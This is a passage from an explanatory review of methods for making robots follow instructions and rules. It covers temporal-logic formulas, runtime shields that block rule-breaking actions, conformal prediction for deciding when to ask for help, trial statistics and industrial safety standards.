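| Formulas in the test | Satisfied the formula, original → adapted | Completed the task, original → adapted |
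|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 41.3% → 82.0% | 90.5% → 89.0% |
| Familiar structure, new numbers | 50.0% → 74.8% | 93.9% → 92.2% |
| New structure | 56.8% → 82.0% | 89.3% → 87.5% |

The original policy satisfied about half of the formulas by chance, and a policy that ignored its formula would have stayed near that level. The gains of 24.8 to 40.7 percentage points are therefore good evidence that the adapted policy uses the formula. The adaptation lowered task completion by at most 1.8 points.

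Imitation alone reached only 59.5% to 64.5%, so the policy learned something from the violating flights that it didn't learn from good examples. Wang and colleagues also tried training the policy to maximise robustness directly. When they weighted robustness heavily, the policy satisfied 78.8% of the familiar formulas but completed only 45.0% of the tasks, because it changed its behaviour more than the requirement called for. For formulas with new numbers, the special encoding of the formula mattered less than the training. The policy still satisfied 70.1% of these formulas when the team wrote the formula as text in the instruction and kept both training stages.

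Even the adapted policy broke the formula in 18% to 25% of runs. Wang and colleagues report formula satisfaction and task completion separately, so the share of runs that achieved both is uncertain. For the familiar formulas, it is between 71% and 82%. The formulas compared only the drone's own coordinates with fixed numbers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the policy could recognise another robot in its camera image and keep away from it.

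In *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) give their policy, TL-VLA, a temporal logic formula as its only description of the task. The formula can name objects and relations, such as on(cup, tray), which the policy has to find in the camera image.

Simply replacing English instructions with logical formulas made the policy worse. On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark with chains of five tabletop tasks, the policy completed an average of 3.49 tasks per chain with English and 2.69 with formulas. Pretraining the model to connect formulas with robot actions and with English descriptions of the same tasks raised the average to 3.80. Pretraining on the same robot data without the formula training gave 3.58, so the formula training itself added fairly little.

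CALVIN gives the robot one task at a time, so it doesn't test whether the policy can follow a long formula. A separate test used 128 unfamiliar formulas that required a simulated Panda arm to reach goals in order and avoid obstacles. TL-VLA's first generated motion satisfied the formula in 18.75% of cases, compared with 4.17% for a policy given English instructions.

The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure, 59.6%, which counts a formula as satisfied if an evaluator later found that at least one of 256 generated motions satisfied it. A robot can carry out only one of those motions, so to reach the higher success rate it would have to identify one that satisfies the formula before moving.

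### Choosing among proposed actions

*Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes this choice every few movements. The policy is never given the formula. It learned from demonstrations to produce plausible short movements, and at each decision it proposes many of them (32 in the navigation tests). For each proposed movement, a second network estimates the probability that each proposition will be true the next time any proposition changes truth value.

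The task automaton then scores the proposals. Let d(q) be the number of transitions from automaton state q to the completed task, and γ a number between 0 and 1. The value of a state and the score of a proposal A are

v(q) = γ^d(q)

U(A) = Σ P(q′ | q, A) · v(q′)

where the sum runs over every possible next state q′. A state from which the robot can no longer complete the task has a value of zero. The robot carries out the proposal with the highest score, the system updates the automaton from what it then observes, and the policy makes new proposals.

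The system computes P(q′ | q, A) by treating the propositions as independent, which can lead to errors. An example is the formula F(k ∧ F f), "go to the kitchen, then to the fridge", with γ = 0.5 and the automaton in its starting state. The values are 1 when the task is complete, 0.5 when only the fridge is left and 0.25 when both are left. The probabilities below are invented.

| Proposal | Probability of kitchen | Probability of fridge | Score if independent | Score if the robot can't be at both |
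|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the kitchen | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Heads for the fridge | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Could end up at either | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

If the kitchen point and the fridge are far apart, the robot cannot be at both at once. But under the independence assumption, the undecided movement appears to have a 25% chance of finishing the whole task in one step, so it beats the movement towards the kitchen. Zoellner and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores such correlations.

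In a simple navigation task, the demonstrations showed only trips to single goals, yet the system satisfied each of three long formulas in all 50 attempts. The best of the earlier methods succeeded in between 12% and 60% of attempts. On six composite instructions in CALVIN's simulated environment, the system averaged 94.3%. It also ran on a real robot arm that had learned from 130 demonstrations of pouring from a box of crackers. The arm was instructed to pour left and then right repeatedly, and it completed three cycles in each of five trials.

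Prohibitions needed an extra component because the automaton represents that a movement leads to an open drawer, but not whether the arm will cross a forbidden region on the way. For such constraints, the system predicts the path of the chosen movement and adjusts it to increase robustness. Across three simulated tasks, this raised the share of runs that met both the goal and the constraint from 14% to 92.7%.

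Zoellner and colleagues say that their controller doesn't guarantee satisfaction. It looks only one change ahead, so progress now can cause problems later. Suppose the robot has to put a ball in a box and close the lid, in any order. Closing the lid first advances the automaton just as much as putting the ball in, but the robot then has to reopen the box. The controller also picks from 32 movements proposed by the policy, which doesn't help if none of them is good.

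### Predictions and observations

PACTS, a method in Quartey's dissertation, combines the two networks. It learns skills that generate a movement together with a prediction of its symbolic effects. For the plush toy, a skill might generate the arm's path and predict that "holding the toy" will become true. A planner can use these predictions to order skills, follow their progress and replan when something goes wrong.

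A learned prediction is better than LIMP's assumption that every grasp works, because it can vary with the situation, such as when the toy is out of reach. But it is still an estimate of what usually happens after a grasping movement. If the robot ended up holding the toy in most demonstrations where the gripper closed around it, the model may predict the same outcome when the toy has slipped out. A monitor that relied on this prediction would then report a successful grasp.

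Zoellner and colleagues found that predicted and actual outcomes can differ widely. They tested two earlier methods, LTLDoG and TeLoGraF, which generate a sequence of future states along with the actions. For single goals such as switching off a light, the generated states reached the goal in 100% of trials, but the simulated robot rarely reached it when it carried out the generated actions.

A robot can use predictions to choose an action, but it needs observations to decide whether the action worked. Zoellner and colleagues separate the two by letting only the observed state advance their automaton. A robot with PACTS could do the same by comparing the predicted "holding the toy" with the width of the gripper or a new photograph, and replanning if they don't match. The observation should come from a source other than the model, because whatever leads the model to generate a bad grasp may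 also make it wrong about the outcome.

### Keeping the specification active during execution

*STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula at every stage, from planning to recovery. GPT-5.4 writes one STL formula for the whole instruction, choosing its propositions from a fixed library. The formula combines constraints that must always hold with a sequence of goals. The system divides the task into subtasks, each with its own goal and a copy of all the constraints. "Keep away from the other robot" therefore applies while the arm picks up a toy, carries it and puts it down.

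For each subtask, a conventional planner finds a path and a controller follows it, recalculating the arm's movements ten times a second. The controller minimises a penalty that rises when the arm leaves the path and falls as the robustness of the formula increases, so the arm can leave the path to satisfy a constraint. Meanwhile, a monitor measures robustness. If the robot violates a constraint or misses a deadline, the monitor sends the details to GPT-5.4, which makes a new plan.

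STeP uses a conventional controller, apart from a network that suggests grasps, so it replaces the learned policy more than it restrains it. It is also less capable on ordinary tasks, succeeding 82% of the time on the standard LIBERO benchmark, compared with 97% for π0.5.

Torshizi and colleagues made LIBERO-Constrained, a benchmark of 49 tasks with explicit requirements, such as keeping out of a region, leaving an object untouched or finishing a stage by a deadline. They compared STeP with SmolVLA, a small VLA, and with a version of STeP in which the language model writes a cost function instead of a formula.

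| System | Completed the task | Violated a requirement | Completed it without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 35% | 53% | 14% |
| Cost function, no formula | 27% | 55% | 20% |
| STeP | 88% | 20% | 80% |

The last column is the one that matters to a user, and neither of the others can replace it. SmolVLA completed 17 of the 49 tasks, but only seven of them without a violation. A low violation rate can also mean the robot did very little. On the seven tasks that combined several kinds of requirement, SmolVLA and STeP each had a violation rate of 14%, but STeP completed six of those tasks and SmolVLA none.

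STeP had an advantage over SmolVLA in this comparison because it read the positions of objects from the simulator, while SmolVLA worked from images. The other baseline had the same information as STeP, but it completed so few tasks that its problems evidently went beyond ignoring constraints. The percentages for STeP and SmolVLA are also rough, because each system ran each task only once. On a real arm, where STeP had to find the objects with a camera, it again had more clean successes than the version without formulas in all four types of task, by up to 45 points.

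Two features of the controller limit what the formula can enforce. Robustness is only one term in the cost function, so the controller can accept a small violation if that greatly improves the other terms. The controller also looks only 1.6 seconds ahead, so a deadline 20 seconds away has little influence on it until it may be too late to meet the deadline.

### Blocking actions that break a rule

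A stricter method checks each action before the robot takes it and blocks any that would break a rule. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2024) presented this method for robots controlled by language models. A person states the rules in English, a language model translates them into LTL, and an expert checks the formulas. The system then combines the formulas into one automaton. When the language model proposes an action, the system works out which automaton state would follow and blocks the action if the robot could no longer satisfy the rules from that state. After blocking an action, the system sends the language model an explanation of the problem and prompts it for another action.

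In one example, a robot in the kitchen has to reach the toilet. It must enter the bedroom before the living room, and the living room before the bathroom. The system blocks the language model's first proposal, the bathroom, and its second, the living room. The model then proposes the bedroom, and from there the robot can continue in the permitted order.

Yang and colleagues tested the system on simulated household tasks with up to five rules each. One set of rules concerned the order of rooms, and the other also involved objects.

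| System | No rule broken, rooms | No rule broken, objects | Task completed, rooms | Task completed, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model not told the rules | 38% | 30% | 90% | 94% |
| Rules in the prompt | 56% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| Safety Chip, unchecked formulas | 84% | 94% | 76% | 88% |
| Safety Chip, checked formulas | 100% | 100% | 98% | 98% |

On a real Spot robot with up to ten rules, Safety Chip again broke none and completed 98% of the tasks. The language model with the rules in its prompt also completed 98%, but it followed every rule in only 34% of runs, and in no run with more than five rules. When a rule contradicted the task, Safety Chip stopped, while the other two systems still attempted the task.

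Blocking guarantees the 100% by making violations impossible, provided that the formula is right, the system knows which propositions are true, and it can predict exactly how an action will change them. Yang and colleagues state the last two conditions as assumptions, and their experiments largely ensured that all three held. The simulator supplied the facts, experts approved the formulas, and the trials with Spot excluded mechanical failures. In the row with unchecked formulas, where only the first condition fails, some violations get through, and the robot completes fewer tasks because wrong formulas also block harmless actions.

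Blocking also works better for prohibitions than for duties. One of the rules was to close the fridge after opening it. Safety Chip can prevent the robot from finishing while the fridge is open, but it can't make the robot close a door that is stuck. For movement, the result depends on how detailed the prediction is. If the system predicts only where "walk to the whiteboard" ends, it will approve the action even if the path passes right beside the other robot.

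*EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) applies blocking to shorter movements and learns the rule from data. A search guided by a language model looks for an STL formula that accepts recordings of good driving and rejects copies altered to include faults such as speeding or tailgating. The formula then acts as a shield for a driving policy. The shield predicts the next five steps for each possible action. If the policy's chosen action would break the formula and a vehicle or pedestrian is close, the shield replaces it with the action that has the highest predicted robustness.

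In a driving simulator, this reduced collisions from 14 to 4 and all infractions from 20 to 7, while the overall driving score rose slightly. The remaining collisions show that a shield, unlike a proof, does not guarantee safety. The prediction can be wrong, the formula may not cover the danger, and if every available action breaks the formula, so does the one with the highest robustness.

A learned formula doesn't have to be written by hand, but nobody has established that it is the right one. In a separate test, the team learned rules for moving among pedestrians, including a minimum clearance of 0.48 metres. The formula rejected only 45.7% of the altered recordings in the category where it performed worst, so a robot could satisfy it while behaving in ways that its developers had deliberately labelled as bad.

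### Higher rates and conditional guarantees

These methods provide two different kinds of assurance. Some make violations less common, and others rule them out under certain conditions.

| Method | What it provides | What that depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Formula as input (Logic-VLA, TL-VLA) | More runs that satisfy the formula | Tasks and formulas similar to those in training |
| Scoring proposals (Zoellner and colleagues) | More runs that satisfy the formula | Good proposals and accurate predictions |
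| Formula in the controller (STeP) | More clean successes, and an alarm after a violation | Correct object positions and a correct formula |
| Learned shield (EvoPlan) | Fewer collisions and infractions | A good formula, accurate predictions and an acceptable alternative action |
| Blocking (Safety Chip) | No violation of the formula | A correct formula, correct facts and an exact model of each action |
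| Calibrated image monitor (Kapoor and colleagues) | A limit on how often it misses a true proposition | New runs that resemble the calibration runs |

A guarantee against violations also requires that a safe action always exists. Safety Chip can stop a robot that proposes only forbidden actions, which is enough for a rule such as "don't enter the bathroom". Stopping can't guarantee "never be near the other robot", because the other robot can drive up to the stopped one. An engineer would have to add an assumption about how the other robot moves or give our robot room to retreat.

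The two kinds of assurance work well together. If a policy breaks the rule half of the time, a filter around it would intervene so often that the robot might never finish its task. A policy that already satisfies the formula in most runs would need blocking less often, and the filter would still catch the remaining violations as long as the facts and predictions it relies on were right.

### Verifying the network itself

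All these methods use a program to influence or check the policy's outputs, without analyzing the network inside. A stronger approach would be to prove that the network never produces a forbidden output, which is possible for small networks with simple inputs. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced a tool called Reluplex and used it to prove properties of networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 neurons and five numerical inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. They proved, for example, that if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the network's score for "no action needed" stays within a fixed limit.

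Size is one obstacle to doing the same for a VLA, since OpenVLA has 7 billion parameters. Later tools have handled much larger networks than Reluplex, but they often verify a narrower property, namely that small changes to an image don't change how a network classifies it.

Stating the property is the harder problem. In the aircraft system, "far away" is a limit on one input number. A VLA receives pixels, and nobody has an exact definition of the set of images in which another robot is less than a metre away. An engineer could use a second network to recognise those images, but the proof would depend on that network being right. A proof about one output would also cover only one small movement. To show that the robot keeps its distance all the way to the whiteboard, the engineer would need a model of how each movement changes the next camera image.

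## How much evidence would be enough?

A formal proof covers a model of the robot and its surroundings. To find out how often a robot follows instructions in real rooms, researchers have to run trials, and what the trials show depends on how many they run and how they choose them.

### What 31 successes out of 39 can show

LIMP planned successfully for 31 of its 39 complex spatiotemporal instructions (79%). Another 39 instructions of the same kind would probably give a slightly different score. A 95% confidence interval shows how far the score might be from the true success rate. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

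*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, prefers the Wilson interval or an exact one, because the usual approximation is unreliable near 0 and 100%. For k successes in n trials, with p = k/n and z = 1.96, *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) gives the Wilson interval as

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

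For 31 out of 39, the interval has a centre of 0.768 and a half-width of 0.124, so it runs from 64% to 89%. For the baselines' 15 out of 39, the interval runs from 25% to 54%.

LIMP and NLMap-SayCan planned for the same 39 instructions, which allows a sharper comparison with McNemar's test, which uses only the instructions where one system succeeded and the other failed. Quartey and colleagues don't publish these pairs, but we can work out the least favourable case for LIMP. LIMP failed on eight instructions, so NLMap-SayCan can have succeeded where LIMP failed at most eight times. Because LIMP had 16 more successes overall, it would then have succeeded 24 times where NLMap-SayCan failed. If the systems were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 0.7% of the time, so LIMP's advantage on these instructions is unlikely to be luck.

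A perfect score also leaves room for doubt. LIMP succeeded on all 25 simple moves. If its true failure rate is f, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result doesn't rule out at the 95% level:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 25 trials, f is about 11%, so LIMP's 100% is compatible with failing one simple move in nine. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. If one of n trials fails, the bound rises to roughly 4.7/n.

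### New rooms and new phrasings

These calculations assume that the trials are independent and that future instructions come from the same source as the tested ones. *Physical AI* points out that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or a period of continuous operation.

LIMP's 150 instructions covered only five environments. Testing more instructions in the same five would narrow the interval for those environments but reveal little about a sixth. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) makes the same point about unfamiliar objects, where the relevant count is the number of objects, not attempts. Even if LIMP had worked well in all five environments, and they had been chosen at random, it could still work badly in up to 45% of environments under the zero-failure bound.

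The wording of the instructions raises the same problem. Quartey and colleagues wrote the 39 instructions themselves, so the interval applies to requests that robotics researchers thought of. People who have never seen the system may leave out more details or change their minds halfway through a sentence. No formula can correct for this, so researchers need to collect requests from the people who will use the robot.

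*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) first defines a distribution of environments, which can vary in objects, tasks, lighting, backgrounds and starting positions, and then draws test environments from it at random. The interval is for average performance over that distribution, so anyone who wants to use the robot outside it can see that the result doesn't apply.

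### How many trials do robot studies need?

Many robot studies run ten or twenty trials per task. According to *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, ten trials give a margin of error of about 30 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%, and 19 points when it is near 90%. It recommends at least 100 trials of a task before drawing conclusions about it, which reduces the margins to about 10 and 6 points. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* also arrives at about 100 for trials on real robots.

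A small number of trials can also make it hard to tell which of two policies is better. *Physical AI* gives the example of policies that succeed in 60% and 70% of 20 trials each. Their Wilson intervals run from 39% to 78% and from 48% to 85%, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Testing both policies from the same starting positions helps because it removes differences in difficulty. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* calculates that this design requires 57 matched pairs to detect a difference of 20 percentage points.

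Researchers can save trials by stopping early, but if they check an ordinary statistical test after every trial and stop when the result looks good, they are more likely to be fooled by a lucky streak. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses a sequential test that stays valid however often evaluators check the results, and it needed up to 70% fewer trials than standard methods. Scoring partial progress also separated policies sooner than counting only complete successes. Partial credit could mislead when the instruction is a prohibition, though, because a robot that gets most of the way past a forbidden area before entering it has still disobeyed.

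Reporting lags behind these methods. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* notes that RoboArena, which compared robot policies in thousands of trials across seven institutions, publishes neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy.

### Using a simulator to save robot time

A simulator can run thousands of trials overnight, but its results may not match reality. One way to correct for this is to repeat a small number of the simulated trials on a real robot and measure the average difference:

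estimate = success rate in all simulated trials + average of (real result − simulated result) in the paired trials

Suppose a real robot succeeds in 39 of 50 paired trials, and 1,000 further trials are run only in simulation. The table uses invented figures for two simulators.

| | Close simulator | Optimistic simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the 1,000 simulated trials | 80% | 92% |
| Simulated successes in the 50 pairs | 40 | 46 |
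| Pairs in which simulation and robot disagree | 3 | 9 |
| Corrected estimate | 78% | 78% |
| Approximate 95% margin | ±7 points | ±11 points |
| Real trials needed for the same margin | 127 | 52 |

The correction gives both simulators the right average, but the optimistic one saves almost no trials. The saving depends on whether the simulator predicts which individual trials will fail.

Some newer simulators are neural networks that learn from recordings to predict the camera image after each movement. They can save engineers the work of modelling every object, but a network trained mostly on successful grasps may show the gripper holding an object that a real gripper would have dropped. The same correction applies to these simulators if the paired trials cover the conditions in question. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* estimates that showing that one simulator predicts reality better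 than another takes several hundred pairs of real and simulated trials.

Simulation results also depend on what information the robot gets. Li and colleagues describe a benchmark, Embodied First Exam, in which an agent using GPT-6 Astra solved 77% of 391 tasks when it could read the simulator's full state and reset without limit. It solved 30% when it had only the robot's sensors and, by default, no resets.

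### Combining the stages

Suppose a robot translates 95% of instructions correctly, finds the right objects 90% of the time and carries out 90% of its plans. These are illustrative figures. If the stages fail independently, the robot completes

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 77%

of its tasks. Independence isn't guaranteed. With the same three rates, the answer could be as low as 75%, if no two stages ever fail on the same task, or as high as 90%, if the failures overlap as much as possible.

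Shared causes usually make failures overlap. Suppose half of the tasks take place in bright rooms, where grounding and execution each work 98% of the time, and half in dim rooms, where each works 82% of the time. Both still average 90%, and overall success rises slightly, to 78%. But the robot now completes 91% of tasks in bright rooms and 64% in dim ones, so it would be much less reliable than average for someone with a dim flat.

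Checks between stages can help more than a small improvement to any one stage. Suppose the robot shows the user the objects it has found, and the user corrects 80% of the mistakes. Grounding then works 98% of the time, and overall success rises from 77% to 84%. If the robot also detects 80% of its failed executions and retries them with the same chance of success, overall success reaches about 90%.

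A check that only stops the robot doesn't raise the success rate, but it turns some silent failures into visible ones. In the original chain, 23% of tasks fail. Stopping the robot after 80% of the grounding errors would leave about 15% of tasks failing without warning. All these gains depend on the check making different mistakes from the stage it checks.

### Conformal prediction

A confidence interval describes an average over many instructions, so it can't show whether a robot's interpretation of a particular instruction can be trusted. Conformal prediction helps by turning a model's confidence scores into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability.

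Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced this approach for robots that plan with language models. Their system, KnowNo, is meant for instructions such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. A language model suggests several actions, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. KnowNo then decides whether to act or ask:

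1. Before the robot starts work, engineers collect a calibration set of N situations like those it will face, and mark the right action in each.
2. They give each situation a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right action. A high score means that the model thought the right action was unlikely.
3. They choose an acceptable error rate ε and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold q is the score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
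4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 1 − q. If one action is left, it carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person.

For example, with 99 calibration situations and an error rate of 15%, the threshold is the 85th lowest score. If that score is 0.7, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.3. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both stay in the set and the robot asks which one to use. If it gives the plastic bowl 0.9, only that bowl stays in the set and the robot goes ahead without asking.

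This works because, if the new situation comes from the same source as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 85% chance of being among the lowest 85, in which case the set contains the right action. This coverage guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, although a poor model leads to larger sets and more questions.

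The guarantee is an average over situations. If three quarters of the instructions are clear and the right action is in the set for 95% of them, coverage could be only 55% for the ambiguous quarter and still average 85%. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set can give too low a threshold. Ren and colleagues adjust for this by using 400 examples and a stricter threshold, so that at least 99% of calibration sets would give the promised coverage. For tasks with several steps, they give the whole sequence the score of its least confident step. Labelling the 400 examples took about four hours for these tasks.

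In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. Over 50 trials, the robot chose the right plan 76% of the time and completed the task 74% of the time, compared with 41% and 38% without help. However, it asked for help in 92% of the trials. The help rate matters as much as the success rate, because a robot that asked about everything would also meet its target.

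KnowNo's guarantee covers the choice of action. It assumes that the robot has described the scene correctly and can carry out the chosen action, and that the person answers correctly. In a real kitchen, with a target of 85%, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only about three quarters of the tasks.

### Guarantees for translation

*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to translating instructions into LTL. The system builds a formula one symbol at a time, querying GPT-4o ten times for each. A symbol's confidence score is the share of valid answers that agree on it. If more than one symbol passes the threshold, the system also queries DeepSeek v3 and keeps the symbols that pass for both models. If several remain, it refers the choice to the user. The score for a calibration formula is based on the lowest confidence from either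 model for a correct symbol at any step, so one threshold covers the whole formula.

The team calibrated the system on 200 delivery and transport tasks. They then tested it on more tasks of the same kind and on unfamiliar ones, such as relaying messages, greeting people and exploring.

| Target | Correct, familiar tasks | Asked the user | Correct, unfamiliar tasks | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
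| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 79.5% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 80.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 84.5% | 6% |

On familiar tasks, the results are close to the targets. Choosing the most frequent symbol each time, without conformal prediction, gave 87.4% on a similar sample. The experiment's description implies 200 tests per target, but 200 tests can't produce a figure such as 94.44%, so the actual number must have been different.

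The guarantee no longer applies on unfamiliar tasks. With a 99% target, the system got 15.5% of the formulas wrong but asked for help with only 6%, so it made most of its errors without asking. Raising the target didn't solve this, because the threshold still came from delivery tasks.

A new user can break the assumption too. One test instruction is to avoid region 5 until reaching street 4 "while" making a delivery, and it is unclear whether the delivery has to wait until the robot reaches street 4. Sundarsingh and colleagues counted only the reading they had intended as correct. They acknowledge that a user who reads such sentences differently from the person who labelled the calibration set may get worse results. The proof also assumes that the user picks the right symbol when asked, which can mean choosing between temporal operators. That is a lot to expect of someone without training,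 since people often misjudge complete formulas.

A system can also refuse to act on a doubtful formula. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) scores each translation by turning the formula back into English and comparing it with the instruction, and by checking whether five translations agree. Its guarantee limits the share of all instructions for which the system accepts a wrong formula. For signal temporal logic with GPT-5.2, the limit was 10% and the system accepted 34.7% of the translations. If wrong acceptances reached that limit, about 29% of the accepted formulas would be wrong (10 divided by 34.7). A user who reads "at most 10% risk" would probably expect no more than 10% of them to be wrong.

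The benchmark used in these tests contains 114 instructions that each appear with conflicting reference formulas, and more calibration data can't resolve what those instructions mean.

### What safety standards ask

Quartey and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both mistakenly call the safety standard IEC 61508 "ISO 61508". The standard covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in many industries, although Yang and colleagues describe it as a standard for factory robots. They suggest that their formulas could in principle meet it, but leave that work outside the scope of their paper.

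IEC 61508 covers safety functions, such as stopping a machine when somebody enters its work area. A dangerous failure prevents such a function from working when people need it. The standard defines four safety integrity levels. For functions in frequent or continuous use, level 2 requires an average rate below one dangerous failure per million hours, and level 3 is ten times stricter.

The main robot standards also start from hazards. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and their installation, and ISO 13482 covers personal care robots. ISO 13482 considers wrong decisions by an autonomous robot as a possible source of harm. But a robot can misinterpret an instruction without creating a hazard, for example by gently delivering a toy to the wrong whiteboard.

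The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, comes closer to addressing instructions. For machines with "self-evolving" behaviour and some autonomy, it requires manufacturers, where relevant, to make the machine respond appropriately to people and communicate its planned actions in a way operators can understand. LIMP's list of subgoals could help communicate those actions. However, the regulation doesn't set a minimum rate of correctly understood instructions, and it isn't clear whether a robot counts as self-evolving if its language model stays fixed after training.

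A planning success rate and a dangerous-failure rate therefore measure different things.

| | Planning success rate | Dangerous-failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Plans that satisfy the instruction | Failures that disable a safety function |
| Unit | Per instruction | Per hour |
| Plan leads to the wrong whiteboard | Counts as a failure | Doesn't count |
| Sensor for the protective stop breaks | Doesn't count | Counts as a dangerous failure |

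Converting failures per plan to failures per hour doesn't make the two figures comparable. If a robot gets ten instructions an hour and 21% of its plans fail, it produces about two failed plans an hour. Some of those plans may leave the robot standing still, while a plan counted as successful could involve carrying a knife past a child. To estimate the danger, an engineer would need to know how often each kind of plan leads to harm and how often a safety function prevents it.

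The hourly rates in IEC 61508 apply to random hardware failures, such as a worn-out relay. For design errors, including software errors, the standard mainly sets requirements for how engineers develop and check the system. A mistranslated instruction is more like a design error than a random hardware failure, because the same sentence may fail every time somebody says it.

Trials alone can hardly establish failure rates as low as the standard's. By the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that a robot has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours takes three million hours without one. That is about 340 years of continuous operation for one robot, or 125 days for a thousand. A significant change to the software could invalidate the earlier hours.

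Engineers therefore usually assign protection against injury to a simpler, separate system, such as a certified scanner that stops the robot when anything comes too close. They can assess the scanner from its design and the failure rates of its parts. It works whether or not the robot interprets the instruction correctly, but it enforces only the distance the engineers set. If a user asks the robot to keep a greater distance, evidence that it does so has to come from trials of the whole system.
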